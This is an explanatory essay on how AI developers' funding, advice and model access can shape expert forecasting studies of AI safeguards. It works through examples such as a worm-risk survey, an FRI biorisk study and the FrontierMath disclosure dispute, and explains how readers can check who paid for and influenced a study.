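# Developer Funding and Input in Forecasting Studies of AI Safeguards

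## What these studies ask and what a developer stands to gain

In a forecasting study of AI safeguards, researchers ask a chosen panel to estimate the probability of some harm, such as a very destructive cyberattack, and how much a safeguard would lower it. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI model for harm. A developer (a company that trains and releases advanced models) can train a model to refuse certain requests, harden it against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its refusals), or restrict who gets access. The panel usually includes both subject experts and superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The researchers then publish a summary of the estimates, usually the median (the middle answer).

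Researchers turn to panels because they have little direct evidence. Laboratory tests can show what a model can do, but not how many people would try to misuse it or how much damage would follow. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research on AI and biological weapons, called the existing studies nascent and often speculative. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI risks have no precedent, so early estimates must rely heavily on expert judgement, as some estimates of nuclear power plant risk do.

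Developers sometimes fund or advise on such research, and they also make the models whose safeguards the panel is judging. Whether a developer was involved in a particular study is a factual question, and involvement does not show that the result is wrong.

### How a study runs

A survey about computer worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, illustrates the steps. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports on the survey for GovAI, a non-profit research centre. Halstead and Righetti ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters and collects forecasts about policies (FRI, *About FRI*). The survey focused on worms that wipe or encrypt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017.

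They first needed a precisely defined outcome. One of their main questions was how likely it was that at least one such worm would cause $10 billion or more of economic damage in 2026. Because small changes in wording can change forecasts a lot, they had a few experts and superforecasters answer draft questions, looked at how people had understood them, and rewrote them. They did this twice.

The authors then invited 33 people by email to join a panel, choosing experts who were available and easy to reach, and paid participants an average of about $700 each. Eight experts and thirteen superforecasters answered the first wave in July and August 2025. Everyone received a 16-page briefing cut down from a draft of the report. The authors left their own probabilities out of it to avoid anchoring the panel.

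The panel first estimated the baseline risk, which in this survey meant the risk assuming no further improvement in AI. It then made a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds. The condition was that a study at the end of 2025 would find that access to advanced AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write "elite exploits" within three months of full-time work. An elite exploit is attack code that takes control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. Under that condition, the median expert put the chance of a $10 billion worm at 41%, about 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, about three times the baseline.

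Both of those conditional figures are for open-weight models without safeguards, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run or alter. The researchers used this unrestricted open release as the baseline and asked how the risk would change under two other policies. Under the first, developers keep the models closed and add refusals and protection against jailbreaks. Under the second, vetted defenders get an unrestricted version four months before the open-weight release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that both policies would reduce the risk, but individual estimates of the size of the reduction varied widely.

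Murray and colleagues used a different method, in which the experts discussed their estimates with each other. For each question, the experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and writing down a first estimate, five minutes discussing it in a small group, and two and a half minutes revising it. The researchers then averaged the revised estimates without pushing for consensus. They also supplied the baseline, a 25% chance that a criminal group succeeds in building malware without AI help, whereas Halstead and Righetti had asked their panel to estimate one. And they told the experts to assume that the attackers already had access to the model's capabilities, either by jailbreaking it or by holding its weights. This assumption leaves safeguards out of the estimates, because the main purpose of a safeguard is to make access less likely. A study can therefore estimate how dangerous a capability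 is without assessing whether a safeguard works.

### Working out a safeguard's effect

Suppose a panel gives these median forecasts for a serious attack in the coming year. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Baseline: no new AI capability | 1% |
| New capability, open weights, no safeguards | 4% |
| New capability, closed weights, no refusals | 2.5% |
| New capability, closed weights, refusals and jailbreak resistance | 2% |

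With open release as the comparator and the last row as the safeguard, the risk falls from 4% to 2%, a drop of two percentage points, or half. The new capability had added three points to the baseline, and the safeguard removes two of those points, or two thirds of the added risk. If *b* is the baseline risk, *c* the risk under the comparator and *s* the risk with the safeguard, the three measures are *c* − *s*, (*c* − *s*)/*c* and (*c* − *s*)/(*c* − *b*).

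If the comparator is instead the closed model without refusals, the same forecasts imply that the safeguard cuts the risk by half a point, or a fifth, and removes one third of the added risk. All six figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a headline claim that a safeguard "cuts risk by half" means little until the reader knows what the researchers compared it with.

Comparing medians can also misrepresent how much a panel expects a safeguard to reduce risk. For example, three panel members might put the risk of open release at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the risk with the full safeguard at 0.9%, 2% and 9%, respectively. The medians are 4% and 2%, as in the table, so the safeguard seems to halve the risk. But two of the three members expect it to cut the risk by only a tenth, which is also the median of the three individual reductions. Careful researchers will state which calculation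 they used.

### Why nobody can score most of the answers

Most forecasts about AI safeguards aren't tested against outcomes the way weather forecasts are. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and over hundreds of days, anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain.

The main reason is that only one of the conditions occurs. A developer either releases a model openly or keeps it closed, so no one can observe the year that would have followed the other choice. Prediction markets have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with people at FRI, explains that a market on a conditional question has to refund everyone's money if the condition isn't met.

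Sometimes neither condition comes about. The baseline in the worm survey assumed no further progress in AI, but Halstead and Righetti report that models' ability to write exploits improved dramatically in 2026. They also think their elite-exploit condition was still unmet when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a version of the strongest model they discuss, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, without strong cyber safeguards. The real 2026 lies between the two situations the panel considered, so a count of the year's worm attacks would not show whether either forecast was good.

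The rarity of attacks makes this worse. Suppose a developer adopts the safeguard in the invented example, and one panellist had put the remaining risk at 2% and another at 4%. If a year passes without an attack, the first panellist had given that result a 98% chance and the second a 96% chance, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.02. It would take about 112 such years in a row, with nothing else changing, for the evidence to favour the first panellist by ten to one.

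A conditional forecast also doesn't directly measure what a reader wants to know, which is how much a safeguard changes the risk. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an election, where the economy may do badly after one party wins because a bad economy got that party elected. Similarly, developers might adopt strict safeguards mainly in worlds where a frightening incident has already occurred, and those worlds are more dangerous to begin with. A panel that answered the literal question could then give a *higher* risk with the safeguard than without it, even if every member thought the safeguard helped. Researchers can tell the panel to hold everything else fixed, which gets closer to the causal question. In a 2026 survey reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had forecasters consider specific scenarios of AI progress, and it claims only that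 this allowed it to "partially identify" the added risk. But no observation will settle a purely causal forecast about one world. FRI researchers are trying to study such forecasts inside a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position and change exactly one thing.

Some related forecasts can be checked against results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory biology, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The same people also estimated the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, but the trial could not show whether those estimates were right.

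In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He still thought the numbers were worth collecting, because officials who debate catastrophic risks already rely on unstated guesses about how likely they are, and published probabilities give people something definite to disagree with. That seems to me a good reason to do the studies, but it leaves readers unsure how much to trust the results.

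A reader can judge an ordinary forecaster by their track record and ignore their method. These studies have no such record, and superforecasters earned their past scores on different kinds of questions. The reader therefore has to judge the process by asking who wrote the questions, who sat on the panel, what the panel read, and who influenced any of those choices.

### Where the forecasts go

Developers can use these studies most directly in their own safety policies, where a company sets out which capabilities it regards as dangerous and which safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches them. Writing such a policy requires turning test results into an amount of risk. Halstead and Righetti point out that this step is usually missing, and that a score on a hacking test, whether strong or weak, doesn't by itself show whether a model is safe to release.

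A forecast can supply the missing step, but the decision still depends on the threshold the company or the law sets. Halstead and Righetti note that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, uses a threshold of $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. Using their own risk model, they estimated the extra expected damage from a first major worm at roughly $1–10 billion a year, which is at or above SB 53's threshold and far below OpenAI's. The comparison is loose because expected damage multiplies the size of an event by its probability. They leave open how much risk is acceptable, and conclude that developers should test for the capability and consider safeguards if it appears.

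An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy also included informal predictions of how much its models would improve between rounds of testing, according to *Powerful predictions*, a forum post on the uses of forecasting. Those predictions came from inside the company rather than from a panel, and they concerned the models' capabilities, not the effect of a safeguard.

It is harder to establish how much influence the outside studies have. FRI's chief executive has written that its work informed decisions on AI companies' "capability scaling policies", which are policies of the kind just described, and that confidentiality prevents him from sharing many details. He may well be right, but he was describing his own organisation's impact in reply to a post that questioned the value of funding forecasting, so he had an interest in making the claim.

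### What a developer might want the answer to be

It's tempting to assume that every developer wants the risk to look small. The invented table shows why that is too simple.

A company that sells access to closed models gains from a wide gap between the 4% for open release and the 2% for a closed model with safeguards, because the gap makes its product look responsible and helps its side in arguments over whether governments should restrict open release. So it may benefit from a *high* number in the second row. The worm survey compared these two situations. Closed weights were also part of the safeguard in FRI's 2025 study of biological risk, which FRI's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises.

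A publisher of open-weight models would benefit if the 4% were close to the 1% baseline, because a capability that adds little risk leaves little for any safeguard to remove. Otherwise, it would benefit if closed models' protections looked weak or open release looked useful to defenders. Many members of the worm panel worried that sophisticated attackers would steal a closed model's weights and strip out its protections, and respondents generally thought that refusals would mostly hold back less skilled attackers. Halstead and Righetti add that closed models with refusals make these capabilities harder to use for defenders as well as attackers.

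Some companies both publish open-weight models and sell closed ones, so their interests conflict. A company about to launch a closed model cares most about the last row, since a remaining risk near the baseline makes the launch easier to defend. A company that already pays for expensive safeguards may want the panel to find that cheap ones don't work, because its rivals would then have to pay for expensive ones too.

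Every developer also has a reason to want accurate forecasts. If it relies on a forecast that understates the risk, it may release something that does serious damage, then face lawsuits and lose customers. If the forecast overstates the risk, the developer spends money on unnecessary safeguards and holds back a product needlessly. This interest in accuracy is the best reason to expect a developer to pay for honest work. But a private forecast serves that interest as well as a published one, so a developer could want an accurate number for its own decisions and still prefer to publish a flattering one.

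### How a developer can be involved

"Funded by" covers several arrangements, and they give a developer very different amounts of control.

General support is money for an organisation as a whole. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a grant notice of February 2025, describes $10.08 million over three years for FRI's research on forecasting, from a philanthropic funder rather than a developer. A funder that gives general support doesn't choose the questions in each study, though an organisation that hopes for renewal has some reason to please it. A grant can also fund a single project. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute tripwire capability evaluations* describes $358,850 for work on tests for capabilities that would serve as warning signs. The funder of a commissioned study orders the work for a stated purpose, and normally picks the topic and often the outcome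 and the comparator as well.

Money can also arrive through a pool. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, alongside several philanthropies. The Meridian Institute administered it at first. The Frontier Model Forum, of which those four companies are founding members, has managed it directly since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close. A researcher with a grant from such a fund has developer money without having dealt with any one developer. (None of this shows that the fund has paid for a forecasting study.)

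Free access to models is also worth money, and it can be harder to replace than funding. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues' panel tried to predict, some of the models had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Researchers ordinarily need the developer's cooperation to get such a version of a closed model, and the developer can refuse the next time they ask.

Advisory input means any say in the questions, scenarios, panel, briefing material or drafts, short of authorship. It costs a developer very little and may shape a study more than a grant does. As the invented example shows, an adviser who suggests a different comparator before the survey opens can change the headline from "half" to "a fifth" without changing any forecast. Comments on a finished draft come too late for that, but they can still change which figure the authors put first. The developer's influence also depends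 heavily on whether it may only correct errors or can also delay publication.

Developers' employees may also sit on the panel. Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts from think tanks, academia, "research labs" and government, which could include developers' staff. These employees often know the models better than anyone else. Seven experts answered every question in that study, and on a panel that small, a few employees can shift the median.

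Co-authorship is the most visible form of developer input. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a literature review rather than a forecasting study, has authors from the developers Mistral AI and Cohere as well as from Stanford University. Readers can see those affiliations on the first page and take them into account. Advice is much easier to miss. Halstead and Righetti thank more than twenty outside reviewers by name but don't list their employers, so readers can't tell from the acknowledgements alone whether any of them worked for a developer.

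## Finding out who paid and who advised

Facts about funding are scattered across the full paper, the institute's website, philanthropies' grant databases, and funders' announcements. The full paper is the best place to start, because the memos and newsletters that institutes often use to publicise a study tend to leave the funding out.

One clear document is enough to prove that a developer paid, but a search like this can hardly ever prove that no developer was involved.

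### The paper itself

Many papers have a short funding statement on the first page or just before the references. A complete one might read like this invented example:

> Developer X paid the institute $400,000 for this study between March and December 2025. The developer proposed the topic and commented on the draft questions but did not choose the panel. It read the draft report two weeks before publication and could point out factual errors, but it had no right to delay or stop publication.

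Everything after the first sentence is a role-of-funder statement, which describes what the funder did and did not control. A large sum may mean that the institute depends on the funder, and the dates of the funding show whether the funder was already involved when the researchers wrote the questions.

Real statements are usually much shorter. In FAS (2026), a report on AI and cyber risk, the Federation of American Scientists thanks the Future of Life Institute for supporting the report and a workshop. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. The acknowledgement shows who the funder was and what the money was for, but not the amount or whether the funder saw a draft.

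The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 national security practitioners, had the same funder. The institute says in the opening lines that it worked "with support from and in partnership with" the Future of Life Institute. "Partnership" suggests that the funder did more than pay, but it could mean anything from writing questions to helping with publicity. Neither statement mentions money from a developer. The funder still has a stake in the results, because a campaign for tighter limits is easier when experts sound worried.

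In medicine, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that authors describe the sponsor's part in designing the study, collecting and interpreting the data, and writing the report, along with any restrictions on submitting it for publication. If the sponsor had no part, the authors should say so. Many AI institutes publish reports on their own websites, where no journal editor can require such a statement.

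A missing funding statement could mean that the institute paid for the work out of general support, that the authors didn't think to include a statement, or that they left a funder out. A statement that the funder had no role is better evidence than no statement. Readers can rarely check it, but the authors would be embarrassed if it turned out to be false.

### Acknowledgements and authors

Developers' advice is most likely to appear in the acknowledgements. A complete entry would give each adviser's employer at the time, what they commented on, and when, as in "Jane Smith (Developer X) reviewed the draft scenarios in May" rather than just "we thank Jane Smith".

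Most acknowledgements are closer to the second version, so the reader has to look people up. This is tedious and not very reliable, because researchers move between institutes and developers, so someone's current job may not be the one they had when they advised. The absence of a developer's employees from the list is only weak evidence that none advised, because some advisers ask not to be named and authors don't always think of an informal conversation as advice.

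The author list is easier to check, but an affiliation normally shows only a person's main employer, not consulting work, shares in a developer, or a job they left six months earlier. Some web pages omit affiliations altogether. For example, the GovAI website's entry for the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2025 study of biological risk lists thirteen authors by name alone. One of them, Luca Righetti, also co-wrote the worm report, and FRI's chief executive has described him as a senior adviser to FRI. The two studies are therefore less independent of each other than their titles suggest, although this isn't a tie to a developer.

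The ICMJE's disclosure form, which each author fills in separately, covers much of this. Authors list all support for the paper itself, however long ago it began. For the previous 36 months, they also list grants, consulting fees, paid travel, advisory board seats, shares, and gifts of materials or services. In a forecasting study, such gifts would presumably include free access to a developer's models. Authors don't have to state how much they received, and an outside adviser who rewrote half the forecasting questions wouldn't have to complete a form because only authors do.

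### Institutes' lists of funders

If the paper leaves this unclear, the next place to look is the institute's page about its funders. A complete entry for judging one study would name the funder, amount, dates and project, and link to the terms. Institutes disclose much less than that, and what they disclose varies.

The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, is among the more detailed. It gives the amount and month of almost every donation it lists. Epoch AI separately lists "collaborations and consultations", including work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Those entries have a year and usually a short description, but no amounts.

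RAND's *How We're Funded* covers a much larger organisation, with more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. RAND, a policy research institute that works mainly for governments and other public bodies, says that "our research is free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever the sponsor is. Many of its reports add that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Because these are general promises about everything RAND publishes, a role-of-funder statement for a single study would be more informative, as it would cover what that study's client did.

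| List | What it covers | Amounts | Funder's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, donations | Donations of $70,000 or more | Yes, with one exception | Not described for each donation |
| Epoch AI, paid and joint work | Client and year; Epoch may omit work under $30,000 | No | Not described for each project |
| RAND | Funders whose projects active in the 2025 financial year came to at least $100,000 | Not beside the names | General assurance of freedom from bias |
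| ICMJE form | Each author's support and interests | Not required | Left to the article itself |

The thresholds matter for forecasting studies because panels are cheap. Payments to the 21 people who answered the first wave of the worm survey would total roughly $15,000, half the amount below which Epoch AI may leave an engagement off its list. Staff time would add to the cost, but a developer could pay for a small panel at many institutes without reaching a disclosure threshold. So a reader can conclude only that a developer missing from a list probably didn't pay for anything large.

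An institute can also limit what it accepts. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. This removes the most obvious financial pressure, but METR still depends on developers for access to models before release.

Epoch AI accepts money from developers, but with conditions. Before taking on a project, it asks whether the work will be public and whether Epoch will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid subsidising its clients. It puts any profit into its research, so paid work can support its other projects. That's a sensible way to run a non-profit, but a developer could be an important source of income for Epoch without having paid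 for the study a reader is looking at.

### What funders publish

Readers can also check a study's funding in funders' grant databases. Open Philanthropy, FRI's largest easily traceable funder, publishes a short notice for each grant. It is now called Coefficient Giving, so searching under only one name can miss some notices.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, the $10.08 million award of February 2025 covers both research on forecasting methods and "applied research" on estimating catastrophic risks and finding early warning signs. The same page lists three smaller awards: $150,000 for a project bringing together forecasters who disagree about AI, $75,000 as a prize for the write-up of an earlier forecasting tournament, and $60,000 for an analysis of past forecasts. Open Philanthropy also gave FRI $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of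 experts who forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. Another $100,000 from Open Philanthropy went towards a test of how well language models can forecast. These awards and the $358,850 for warning-sign tests total about $11.9 million, not counting an earlier grant in December 2022.

Funding notices are a few sentences long and mostly give an amount and a purpose. The purpose is useful because it shows how closely a grant is tied to one piece of work. A complete notice would also state whether the funder could comment on questions or drafts.

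Developers don't usually keep public grant databases, so their payments to researchers are more likely to appear in a blog post, the technical report for a new model, or the announcement of a joint fund. Anthropic, for example, has written that it was co-sponsoring a study of whether AI helps people with real laboratory tasks, through the Frontier Model Forum and with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. This sounds a lot like the laboratory trial, run by Active Site, whose results Parry and colleagues asked a panel to predict. The similarity doesn't prove they are the same study, but a reader can check whether these funders are listed in the trial's own paper.

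Even if developers helped pay for the trial, that wouldn't show who paid for the forecasts. Parry and colleagues write that Active Site approached FRI in August 2025 because it wanted predictions of its results and of how those results would change people's estimates of biological risk. The post doesn't name anyone who paid for the survey.

### FRI's work on biological and cyber risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk is a good test of the search because it produced a striking result about safeguards and many people will read only a summary of it. The institute names no funder in its summary memo, but it does mention SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped it test whether OpenAI's o3 model could match a team of virologists. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, so the test didn't necessarily require OpenAI's help. A thorough reader would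 still check whether SecureBio does paid work for developers.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s newsletter announcement, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, doesn't name a funder either, though it ends by inviting readers to get in touch if they would like to fund FRI's work. GovAI's page for the study, which reproduces the paper's abstract, also names no funder.

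Authors wouldn't normally put a funding statement in the memo or the announcements, so its absence there means very little. These documents don't establish whether a developer paid for the study. Anyone who wants to say who paid, or whether a developer commented on the questions, has to cite the full paper.

Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) at the time, but linking any particular grant to the study is guesswork. FRI's biggest traceable grant came in February 2025, and GovAI dates the study to July 2025. But the survey must have been over, or nearly over, by the time that grant could have paid for much, because FRI reports that AI models reached some of the capabilities in the months after the survey, and its test of o3 dates from April. The support from December 2022 is a more likely source of funding for the early work. The grant for warning-sign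 tests also seems close to the study's subject, since the study asked how risk would change if AI passed various tests.

Even less is public about FRI's research on cyber risk. Its chief executive wrote in 2026 that FRI had finished private research on AI and cybersecurity and would publish some of it soon. He also wrote that FRI had "focused partnerships" with some of the companies and public bodies trying to manage AI's risks. He didn't say who had asked for the private research, whether anyone had paid for it, or whether the worm survey that FRI ran with Halstead and Righetti came out of it. Any client could have been a developer, but it could just as well have been a government agency or a philanthropy, which FRI also advises.

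When an institute publishes part of a private study, readers need to know who chose that part. If a client paid for forecasts about five safeguards and let the institute publish only the two that did well, the public would get a misleading picture even if every published number were accurate. A good role-of-funder statement would say whether the client could veto publication of any result.

### FrontierMath

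All the checks so far depend on somebody being free to disclose the funding. A contract prevented this for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to measure AI models. FrontierMath is a benchmark rather than a forecasting study, but the funding problem is the same, because a developer paid for a test that later made one of its products look good.

Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write original problems and announced the benchmark in November 2024. The first version of the paper didn't mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI revised the paper at about the same time to thank OpenAI for its support.

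Most people seem to have missed the change. In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong pointed it out and wrote that many of the people who worked on the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, replied that the institute had made a mistake. He said its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally.

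Later that month Epoch AI gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except for about 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. This held-out set lets Epoch AI check whether a model does much worse on problems whose answers its developer has never seen.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, compared with the original 25%. But the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its version use more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. Any of those differences could explain much of the gap.

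The delay caused harm because mathematicians decided whether to contribute without knowing who would own their work, and some might have refused had they known. Even a careful reader of the paper's first version would have thought FrontierMath had no ties to the companies it measured, because the paper didn't mention any. Readers can find out about a secret contract only if someone later reveals it, so it makes sense to compare the funding statement in the newest version of a paper with those in earlier versions.

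Epoch AI now says on its funders page, "we are committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". Including data access is useful because OpenAI's access to the solutions caused at least as much concern as its money. The page lists OpenAI for the development of FrontierMath, and again in 2026 for a data audit and work on a related set of unsolved problems. It also lists Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, for an evaluation of DeepMind's own mathematics system on FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving donated $70,000 for improvements to the benchmark, and Schmidt Sciences supported a pilot of the unsolved problems.

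### Funders with ties to developers

A study that takes no money from AI developers can still be funded by someone who owns part of one. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other participants. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropy that supports research on AI risk.

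All of these appear on Epoch AI's published list. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in donations with a stated amount. FRI also depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. The 2021 announcement doesn't show what any of the three investors owns today, so anyone who relies on it should give its date.

Funders and developers have also had personal ties. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its grant notice disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky subsequently joined its staff.

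Critics, many of whom support open-weight models, think these connections help explain why so much research finds open release dangerous, because Anthropic's investors could gain from restrictions on it. One critic raised the point in an online discussion of a RAND experiment on whether language models would help people plan a biological attack. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, was then a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could choose some of the company's directors, and Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $15 million. The critic thought this should count for something but didn't claim to know how much.

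He also objected to the experiment itself. RAND had barred all the teams from using printed sources. Language models have probably learned from many textbooks, so the teams with a model had something close to a textbook and the others didn't, which could make the models look more dangerous than they are. Someone else replied that RAND had set the rule to keep the teams' conditions the same. He thought the design was realistic in other ways, since each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, and RAND compared teams that had a model with teams that had only the internet.

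The results RAND published in January 2024 didn't fit the suspicion very well. RAND reported no statistically significant difference between the plans that teams made with a language model and those made without one. Anthropic has also stated that Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. The study shows that an institute with such ties can publish a finding that is inconvenient for the interest they supposedly serve, though one result can't show that these ties never matter.

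Defenders of the philanthropies can also point out that Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were paying for research on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so their concern can't have started with their investment. It also isn't clear which way the investment would bias them, since a study that found Anthropic's safeguards hardly work would hurt the company.

The more serious worry about philanthropic money is that it can affect which studies exist, even if nobody involved has a financial stake through shares. A funder who thinks AI is very dangerous will tend to support researchers who agree, and those researchers will tend to ask about the dangers that worry them. This can happen without the funder giving instructions or reading drafts. A disclosure form wouldn't reveal it, because everyone involved could truthfully write that the funder had no role in the study.

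Institutes can have investments of their own. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money to spend if AI takes off, which is when it expects its work to matter most. It doesn't name the companies or the amounts on its funders page. Few readers would think to look for an institute's shareholdings, and they would have had no practical way to find out about these if Epoch AI hadn't disclosed them.

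## Checking how the questions, panel and briefing were chosen

A funding search can show that a developer had the chance to influence a study, but rarely whether it did. The study's design is easier to check because researchers usually publish at least part of it. The design includes decisions about which harm to ask about, what to compare the safeguard with, whom to invite to the panel and what to give them to read. Some of these decisions can double or halve the study's main estimate.

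### The 2025 biological risk study

In its study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's baseline forecast was 0.3%. FRI then described thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities. For some, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%.

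For the safeguard questions, FRI used a different scenario, telling the panel to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. Under the 50% assumption, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

AI adds 1.25 − 0.3 = 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, and the measures remove 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 points. That is about 89% of the added risk (0.85 / 0.95), or 68% of the total risk. FRI says the measures come "close to negating" the increase, which is fair, though the remaining risk is still a third higher than the baseline.

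The 89% is less exact than it looks. If the Forecasting Research Institute rounded the 0.3% and the 0.4% to one decimal place, the unrounded medians could give anything from 80% to 100%. The institute's abstract on GovAI's website includes the 0.3%, the 1.5% and the 0.4% but omits the 1.25%, so a reader could easily use the 1.5% by mistake. That would give 92%, which mixes two scenarios because the 1.5% is unrelated to the influenza question.

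The 89% comes from comparing medians, so it may not be what the typical expert expects. Here is an invented panel of five with the same medians as the study.

| Expert | Baseline | With AI, no measures | With AI and measures | Share of added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.15% | 33% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 50% |
| C | 0.3% | 2% | 0.4% | 94% |
| D | 0.5% | 1.25% | 0.9% | 47% |
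| E | 1% | 5% | 3% | 50% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 50% |

Four of these five people expect the measures to remove half of the added risk or less. In the real panel, the median of the individual reductions may have been much closer to 89%, or even above it, but we would need that median to know.

### What the 0.4% combines

In the key findings of its summary memo, FRI attributes the fall to AI companies adopting "anti-jailbreaking measures" and to a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders. Later in the memo, FRI adds that the most advanced models would be "required to be proprietary (closed weights)". Someone who read only the key findings wouldn't know that the experts were assuming nobody would publish those models' weights. The forum announcement *forecasting biosecurity risks from llms* describes these conditions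 only as mandatory screening and "AI model safeguards".

Developers can keep their own weights closed and make their own models harder to jailbreak, but they can't impose a legal duty on DNA suppliers. A single developer also can't ensure that all weights stay closed, because it can't stop competitors from publishing theirs. "Safeguards cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%" is therefore wrong as a claim about what developers can achieve, and even more wrong about what one company can.

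The combined figure is consistent with the model safeguards accounting for very different shares of the fall, as two more invented panels show.

| Median forecast | Neither measure | Model safeguards only | Screening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 1.25% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Panel 2 | 1.25% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Panel 1 thinks model safeguards account for most of the effect, and Panel 2 thinks screening does. A researcher who published only the first and last columns would report the same result for both panels.

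Separate figures help a great deal, but they don't settle how much of the reduction is due to each measure. In Panel 2, model safeguards remove 0.25 points if they are added first, but only 0.10 points if screening is already in place. The measures overlap because an attacker who can't buy the DNA is stopped whether or not a chatbot would have helped.

Refusals and DNA screening could also strengthen each other. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, lists help with getting around DNA screening among the AI capabilities that would worry him. If refusals block that kind of help, screening works better.

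The Forecasting Research Institute's newsletter, the memo and the abstract all give the fall to 0.4% for both measures together. Readers who want a figure for model safeguards alone need to take it from the full paper, and should check there whether the experts considered closed weights and jailbreak resistance separately.

### The worm survey

In their worm survey, Halstead and Righetti asked about two policies separately and compared both with open release without safeguards, which made the policy question simpler to interpret. A developer could adopt either policy for its own models without a new law.

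Their closed-model policy still bundles refusals, jailbreak resistance and access only through the company's servers, so users never get the model's weights. A reader can't tell how much of the expected reduction the panel attributed to refusals and how much to keeping the weights closed. But a developer does at least control every part of the policy.

The results are much less clear-cut than those for biology. The two waves of the survey had 21 and 17 respondents, and only the first wave covered the policies. Of its eight experts, two answered a shortened version. Several respondents doubted that a four-month head start would give defenders enough time, and some thought the open release that followed would undo much of the benefit. Halstead and Righetti conclude that there was no clear consensus on which policy would reduce the risk most. The survey had too few respondents and too much disagreement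 for any of its percentages to be quoted as the effect of a safeguard.

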